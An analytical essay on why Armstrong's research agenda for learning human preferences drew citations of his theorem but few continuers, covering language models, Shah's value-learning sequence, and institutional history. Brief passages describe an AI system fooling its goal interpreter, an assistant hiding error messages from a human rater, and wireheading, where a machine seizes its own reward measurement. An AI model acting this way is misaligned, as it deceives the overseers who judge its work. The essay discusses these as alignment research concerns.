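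As the post summarises it, MIRI's reply is that the main difficulty was always making a machine care about human values, not making it understand them. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, recalled people saying that of course a machine could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value. According to the post, caring is indeed a separate problem, and GPT-4 does not solve it. The post's claim is only that MIRI used to present both problems as hard.

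The distinction matters for the agenda as well as for the dispute about what MIRI once believed. $U_H$ was supposed to be a goal for a machine, so it has to remain correct when a machine pursues it. In the discussion of his post on language models, Armstrong said that a machine with the goal "ensure human flourishing" could succeed more easily if the words shifted in meaning. A commenter answered that this could happen only if the same system both pursued the goal and interpreted it. Armstrong replied that if the systems were separate, the one pursuing the goal would have a reason to fool the one interpreting it. The assistant that hides its error messages fools a human rater in this way, and replacing the rater with a language model that reads the same log would not help.

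Language models also choose differently from people when they set goals for themselves. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The task was artificial, and Molinaro and colleagues say the results need confirmation in real applications. Still, a model that describes human goals well may not choose the goals a person would.

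### Whether this makes the agenda unnecessary

The case for setting the agenda aside is fairly strong. Armstrong expected that a machine would need either a deliberate definition of people's preferences or a very good brain scanner to interpret someone like Alice. Language models now do this passably in ordinary cases, and nobody had to list human biases or weigh partial preferences first. Armstrong wrote that, with caveats about symbol grounding and concept extrapolation, language models overcome the problem of learning human goals from behaviour. LaCroix goes further in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, arguing that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication.

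Some readers thought even Armstrong's caveats were too cautious. One argued that language is a rich model of the world, so a capable enough language model will learn what "human" and "flourishing" refer to, and will extend these concepts correctly if they are natural. Another reader replied that people do not share a single concept of flourishing.

The two sides differ most over unfamiliar situations. De Font-Reaulx points out that a music service can predict what someone will think of a band they have never heard, because other people with similar tastes have heard it. He expects purely statistical methods to fail for a technology that does not exist yet, because nobody has reacted to it. A language model may avoid this problem because it can also reason from what people are known to value, much as he infers that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. But where people have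 no settled view, the model can't learn one from their writing, and its answer will depend on the wording of the question and on what the raters happened to reward.

According to the post about MIRI, it is unreasonable to demand that a machine have better moral judgement than an average person. That seems right for a machine that carries out requests under supervision, but it is harder to accept for ambitious value learning, where the machine would keep acting on its judgements in situations that no average person has thought about. People who disagree about how much GPT-4 showed often mean different things by "human values". Some mean what people say when asked, and others mean what people would conclude after much longer and better reflection.

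A language model also leaves open how to resolve conflicts within one person. If we describe Alice's plan, her craving and her disapproval of cravings, a model will readily recommend the cafe or the doughnut. Armstrong's procedure would also recommend one, using weights and rules that are partly arbitrary but written down. A critic can find the rule that lets a strong craving outweigh a considered plan and argue for changing it. In a language model, the equivalent rule is spread across billions of learned numbers, so a critic can only test the model on more examples.

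## Why the theorem was cited and the agenda had few continuers

Armstrong suggested in early 2023 that language models could supply normative assumptions. By then his agenda had been public for more than three years, and he had stopped working on most of it. Language models may therefore explain why people have not gone back to the agenda, but not why so few took it up to begin with.

### What people did with the theorem

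The claim that researchers cite the theorem widely is based on impression rather than measurement. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collects research on the safety of transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) and records citation totals for nearly every item that had them. The totals came from Google Scholar without the dates of the citations, so they can't show whether interest in a paper grew or faded. Riedel and Deibel also warn that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and they point out that the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones.

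Rankings also depend on what counts as safety research. In the discussion of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a researcher noted that the database omitted a paper that would have led the 2019 list by a wide margin. Riedel replied that to judge whether a paper was notable, he would need to know how often safety papers cited it, not just its total citations. The theorem's citation count has the same limitation, because much of the IRL literature is about robots and driving. A roboticist who mentions the theorem in a list of known ambiguities has not taken a position on human values.

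The table gives five examples of what people other than Armstrong and Mindermann used the theorem for.

| Who used it | For what |
|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, learning human biases from data | As a premise: it explains why their method needs extra assumptions |
| Lang and colleagues, on raters who see only part of what happened | As a caution about inferring rewards from human choices |
| Shah's sequence of posts on value learning | As one step in a case against ambitious value learning |
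| Stuart Russell, in the exchange about Kasparov | To dispute that it matters in practice |
| An essay comparing preferences with the laws of physics | To dispute the argument about simplicity |

Five examples are too few to show how common each use is, and they probably underrepresent passing mentions. None of them extends the proof. In the first three, the writers needed only its conclusion.

The simplest reason the theorem was cited while few people continued the agenda may be that a researcher can comply with the theorem by stating an assumption in one sentence, then move on to other work. In a forum discussion, Shah compared the situation to induction. Nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming something like the future resembling the past, yet he was happy to build that assumption into a machine. He thought there might be an equally reasonable assumption connecting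 facts about people to conclusions about what a machine ought to do. So someone can accept the theorem and still see no need for Armstrong's particular way of supplying the missing assumptions.

One of the NeurIPS 2018 referees complained that the paper lacked solutions, but this may even have helped the theorem get cited. Researchers with very different plans could all cite it, whereas building on the agenda meant accepting much of Armstrong's view of what preferences are.

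Only Steiner clearly built on the agenda. Ku and Worley worked on similar questions but started from their own ideas. Most research agendas probably attract no direct continuers, but without comparing this one to others of the period, it is hard to say whether one is unusually few.

### A friendly reception

Few people continued the agenda, but not because readers disliked it. LessWrong's moderators chose it for the site's list of recommended posts, and the moderator who announced this called it useful and comprehensive. Another reader said that several times they thought of an obstacle and then found that the next section dealt with it. A third was excited about the agenda and called it impressive work.

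Armstrong called the post a first public draft and asked for help making it clear, rigorous and practical, which meant turning its vague parts into mathematics and eventually into code that people could test. He also welcomed anyone who wanted to pursue the research over the long term. The moderator who recommended the post found it accessible as a layman but said they had not verified it. Approval of this kind takes little effort, and a post can receive it even if nobody plans to do the work.

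The readers who engaged most closely with the agenda tended to have their own approaches already. Steiner said at once that it resembled things he had been thinking about, and Wei Dai wanted to understand how people reason philosophically before trying to extend their preferences. Such readers are good critics, but they have less reason than a new student to adopt someone else's programme.

### Twelve pages and a collection of stubs

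The theorem fits in one short paper, which takes up twelve pages of the NeurIPS proceedings according to dblp, a computer science bibliography. Armstrong later explained it to LessWrong readers in a five-minute talk, part of a series by authors on the site. A reader can check the central proof in a minute and knows exactly what to cite.

The agenda is a long forum post that relies on many shorter ones, most of which Armstrong described as stubs that only hinted at a solution. He wanted to find out early whether any part of the plan was impossible, so he preferred sketching every part roughly to polishing a few and leaving gaps. He thought that a lot of machine learning might be enough to fill in an unfinished part, but that a conceptual mistake could ruin the whole method.

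That is a sensible way for one person to explore a large problem, but it makes it hard for others to join in. A student who wanted to improve the formula for combining partial preferences first had to learn what a partial preference is, from a post that leaves the preference's weight poorly defined, and then accept that somebody would eventually find a way to identify such preferences in a brain. Armstrong also kept editing the agenda to add links to newer ideas, so what the student had to learn kept changing.

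Academic credit was also harder to get. For 2019 to 2021, dblp lists two papers by Armstrong, the one on pitfalls of learning a reward function online and another on using chess to study AI systems that only answer questions. Neither presents the agenda. Riedel and Deibel included some influential forum posts in their database but left all of them out when they compared the output of different organisations, because their coverage of posts was too haphazard. One purpose of the database was to help donors judge those organisations, and a researcher who spent 2020 extending the agenda in forum posts would have added nothing to the comparison.

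Still, the agenda's form explains why it was cited less than the theorem better than it explains why few people continued it. Academic authors mostly cite papers, but the people most likely to continue the agenda were already reading LessWrong, and many of them did their own research there. With web posts included, Riedel and Deibel's count of technical work rose from 125 items in 2019 to 161 in 2020. Shah's sequence was also a series of forum posts, and people read and used it.

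### Whether the Value Learning sequence put people off

Shah published his sequence between late 2018 and February 2019, a few months before the agenda appeared. He said near the beginning that he would argue, largely through other people's posts, that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong aim.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning* summarises an argument in which the theorem is central. Matching human performance is not enough for a machine, because economic pressure would then lead people to use unsafe methods that perform better. The theorem then implies that the machine needs a model of people's mistakes that it can't learn from behaviour alone, and any model a designer writes down will be wrong in some respect. Someone who stopped reading there could reasonably decide to work on something else.

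But Shah goes on to list ways forward in the post, and he includes Armstrong's work. He recommends one of Armstrong's posts as an introduction to looking inside the planner, and says that many of the others address parts of the same problem. He also links to a framework for finding a utility function that is adequate instead of perfect, which is how Armstrong described his own aim in the agenda. Shah declined to comment on how feasible these approaches were, because he thought it hard to judge an idea from what its developers had written so far. Anyone looking for a constructive project could have found Armstrong's through this list.

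The sequence may have had a subtler effect by teaching readers how to examine proposals. Dai suggested that a machine could begin by learning only how a person would like to live while that person worked out their values. They might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to, and some help from the machine. The machine would then learn the rest of their values from the lives they would lead under those conditions. Shah restated this as a model of human error in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except saying how they want their lives to go. Dai admitted that he was almost certainly mistaken about that too. He wanted to be free from manipulation only because he did not know how to safely let a machine argue with him about his values.

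It is easy to find an exception once somebody has restated a proposal like this. The same could be done to Armstrong's definition of a preference. It implies that the comparisons people make in their own thoughts are broadly the right place to look for their preferences, and we can all think of comparisons we would disown. Shah did not think such exceptions were fatal. He told Dai that a machine might still infer a utility function close enough to the right one for the future to go very well.

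His deeper doubts were about the target. In the comments on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, he said he leaned towards thinking that a machine that explicitly maximises expected utility was the wrong framework. He preferred work in which a person and a robot together pursue a goal that the robot does not represent explicitly. In a podcast conversation with Shah, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris went further and said that researchers should try to avoid any strategy that treats people as maximising expected utility. Shah later put the chance that treating people this way, as an approximation, would turn out all right at perhaps 10 per cent.

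Armstrong agreed that people have no utility function, and wanted to construct one for them. But a careful method for constructing one would have had little appeal to someone who thought a utility function was the wrong thing to give a machine. Two of the agenda's commenters had doubts of this kind, as described earlier. So the sequence may well have discouraged some people from joining the agenda, though probably less because of the theorem than because of a view about utility functions that was spreading anyway.

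While others in those discussions were moving away from Armstrong's approach, one commenter on Shah's post wanted to begin with a psychological account of what values are and how the brain represents them, and to derive utility functions afterwards, because a utility function does not show how it should be revised when someone's concepts change. This proposal is close to both the 2019 agenda and the problem Armstrong turned to next, which suggests he had potential collaborators.

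### Nothing for a newcomer to run

The agenda starts by identifying partial preferences, which requires some solution to symbol grounding. Armstrong thought the solution only had to be good enough to define partial preferences. He argued for planning the later steps in advance, because researchers could judge a solution more easily if they knew what they needed it for. That is true, but it left everyone working on the later steps dependent on a result that nobody had.

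It also left them with little to measure. Armstrong expected that a real machine could approximate $U_H$ only very badly in a formal sense. His only full worked example was the invented robot that sorts eggs and cubes. A machine-learning student in 2019 could not download a dataset, run two versions of the procedure on it and see which did better.

Armstrong seems to have felt this lack himself. He told AXRP that his team had begun with image classification because it was the easiest place to start and might have commercial uses. By then he needed practical results to improve the theory further. When Filan asked about the formal side, he answered that how easily human values extend to new environments is "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

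Armstrong's favourite historical example helps to explain why. The men who declared it self-evident that all men are created equal did not intend to give women the vote, yet he thinks their declaration led fairly directly to the suffragettes. People have many conflicting instincts about fairness, and a storyteller can use them to justify almost any behaviour. Legal equality preserved some of these instincts but not others, and people starting again from the same instincts might have arrived at a different idea of equality. Armstrong knows of no theory under which such extensions must succeed or must fail, so he wants far more experience of when they succeed and when they fail.

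There are two reasons not to put too much weight on this explanation. First, Kosoy and Ku kept developing their proposals, which were at least as far from an experiment. Second, parts of the agenda were testable from the start. Someone could have asked several hundred people one question each about the small violin, varied the time of day and the wording, and checked whether a model trained on their answers could correct other people's answers. Someone else could have collected inconsistent comparisons between dinners or holidays, applied the energy formula, and asked people whether they recognised the resulting scores as their own. These studies would have required a psychologist but no brain scanner, and Armstrong was addressing people who mostly worked on mathematics and software.

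### One person's project

Armstrong wrote the agenda and nearly all the posts it relied on, and he was the person who knew how they fitted together. When he turned to model splintering in 2020, nobody else could carry on the remaining steps.

Armstrong was in a similar position in March 2022, when he told EA Forum readers that both mainstream AI researchers and AI safety researchers neglected value extrapolation, and that his team had had to generate most of the key concepts themselves. He was introducing a new company, which gave him a reason to describe the field as empty, and he acknowledged overlaps with several established areas, including transfer learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Even so, the claim is striking after more than a decade of discussion on forums where people knew his work well.

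People also misunderstood concept extrapolation, the later project. Armstrong told AXRP that a lot of what they seemed to think about it was wrong. Some believed, for example, that he hoped to build up gradually from image classification to aligning powerful machines, when the images were only a toy version of a plan he already had. That project had a benchmark and a company behind it. The 2019 agenda had neither, so readers probably did not find it much easier to understand.

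In the interview, Armstrong called concept extrapolation the very centre of alignment, because nobody has defined "safe" or "flourishing" precisely enough to cover every possible future. He did not describe his change of direction as giving up. On this view, he had set aside the rest of the agenda to work on its most important step. He also referred Filan back to the agenda when explaining how people's meta-preferences could rule out absurd extensions of their values.

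But Armstrong now gave designers' own judgement a larger role. A designer who tells a clickbait filter to be suspicious of numbered lists is making a judgement about what is good for people, even though the choice looks technical, because clickbait means material that attracts people's attention when it is not good for them. Armstrong expected some choices about how to extend values to involve similar judgements, and did not object. He hoped, for instance, to find a formula for wireheading, where a machine seizes control of the measurement of its own reward, and put the odds that a good enough one exists at 40 per cent. If he found it, he would add it to the definition of the method. That would supply a normative assumption, as the theorem requires, without first looking for it in anyone's mental models.

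The best explanation for the small number of continuers seems to be that the agenda depended on Armstrong and lacked an experiment that others could pick up. This fits the timing, since progress on most of the agenda slowed when he changed subject. It does not fully explain why nobody had joined him before that, but others had only about a year to do so.

### Methods that did not need the agenda

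Companies that build language models got useful results from human feedback without settling what a preference is. This must have reduced interest in the agenda, but it can only partly explain the lack of continuers, because Armstrong had moved on by 2020, before RLHF became the standard way to train products that millions of people use.

Armstrong had partly foreseen why people would work on other things. He argued in the agenda that any future shaped mainly by AI would have to contain solutions to all the problems he listed, but that the solutions might be implicit. If a machine only answers questions and people decide what to do with the answers, those people supply the symbol grounding and the sense of what matters. Developers can put off explicit solutions for as long as this works. He worried that it would stop working gradually, as machines put people in situations nobody had faced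 before, and that people might not notice.

By this reasoning, the success of RLHF shows that developers have been able to postpone the problem, not that the agenda was unnecessary. But researchers choosing what to work on next year will usually prefer a problem that causes trouble now, and the argument that trouble from this one will arrive unnoticed does not help them decide when to start.

Competition helps explain why the agenda has not revived. In 2023, its author was turning to language models for the missing assumptions.

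### The institute and the theorem's other author

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, much too late to have started the agenda's decline, although the institute was in trouble during the same years. Oxford's philosophy faculty had imposed a hiring freeze on it in 2020. Armstrong launched Aligned AI in February 2022, and when he spoke to AXRP later that year, Filan introduced him as a former senior researcher at the institute.

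The hiring freeze is a more plausible explanation. It began within about a year of the agenda's publication and would have prevented the institute from hiring a junior researcher to work on it with him. But there is no evidence that he had anyone in mind, and he had invited collaborators from anywhere.

Publication figures do not help much either. According to Riedel and Deibel, the institute was one of the largest producers of technical safety research, and it produced fewer technical papers in 2020. But so did OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, to which the freeze did not apply. Across all the safety-focused organisations in the database, the number of such papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while the number from everywhere else rose from 19 to 32. Riedel and Deibel had no convincing explanation, though they mentioned the pandemic and the possibility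 that they were missing recent papers.

Sören Mindermann had left even earlier. His paper with Armstrong already gives his address as the Vector Institute in Toronto. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*, he worked on learning human preferences there and at Berkeley, so he did not drop the subject at once. He then took a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and later worked with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, as scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report.

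Mindermann's later papers are on other subjects. ML Anthology's *Mindermann, Sören* lists work from 2021 to 2024 on estimating the effects of treatments, choosing which examples to train on, and catching language models in lies by asking them unrelated questions. LLMpeople's *Sören Mindermann*, an entry in a public directory last reviewed in March 2026, describes him as a research scientist at Anthropic.

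None of this suggests that he had come to doubt the theorem. Helping to prove an impossibility result as a young researcher did not oblige him to spend the next decade getting around it, and he moved to questions that more people were asking. So the one person who had worked through the problem with Armstrong from the beginning was not available to continue the agenda.

### Armstrong's odds, seven years later

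Armstrong began the agenda by estimating that its approach had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and that there was a 95 per cent chance some of its ideas would be very useful for other alignment methods.

Nobody can check Armstrong's 10 per cent estimate yet, because nobody has tried the whole route. Even a clear failure would be the outcome he considered most likely. He saw many places where details were missing but no large gap in the concepts. He warned, however, that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make great progress towards AI in one summer, could have said the same about their plan with some justification.

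The 95 per cent prediction is more open to doubt. On a generous reading it has already come true, since concept extrapolation grew out of the agenda's step from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and Armstrong counts it as progress. But he presumably meant that his ideas would be useful to others too. On that stricter reading, someone else must develop a method that works better because of partial preferences, one-step hypotheticals or the rules for combining them. Steiner's posts come closest, but they remain theoretical.

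How far this should lower the estimate depends on how quickly useful ideas usually spread. Suppose that if the ideas were going to be very useful to others, there was still an even chance of seeing no clear case by now, while if they were not, we would certainly see none. The absence of a case then reduces 95 per cent only to about 90:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05} \approx 0.90$$

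If four out of five useful ideas would have proved useful by now, the result is about 79 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the calculation also starts from Armstrong's confidence, which is very high for a first draft. A reader who started at 50 per cent would end at 33 per cent or 17 per cent on the same two assumptions.

The absence of a case is also weaker evidence than it would be if many people had tried the idea. Hardly anyone has tested whether short first questions give better data than long ones, or whether recording the strength of each comparison improves on counting votes. Companies now collect millions of human judgements a year, so either test would be much cheaper than in 2019.
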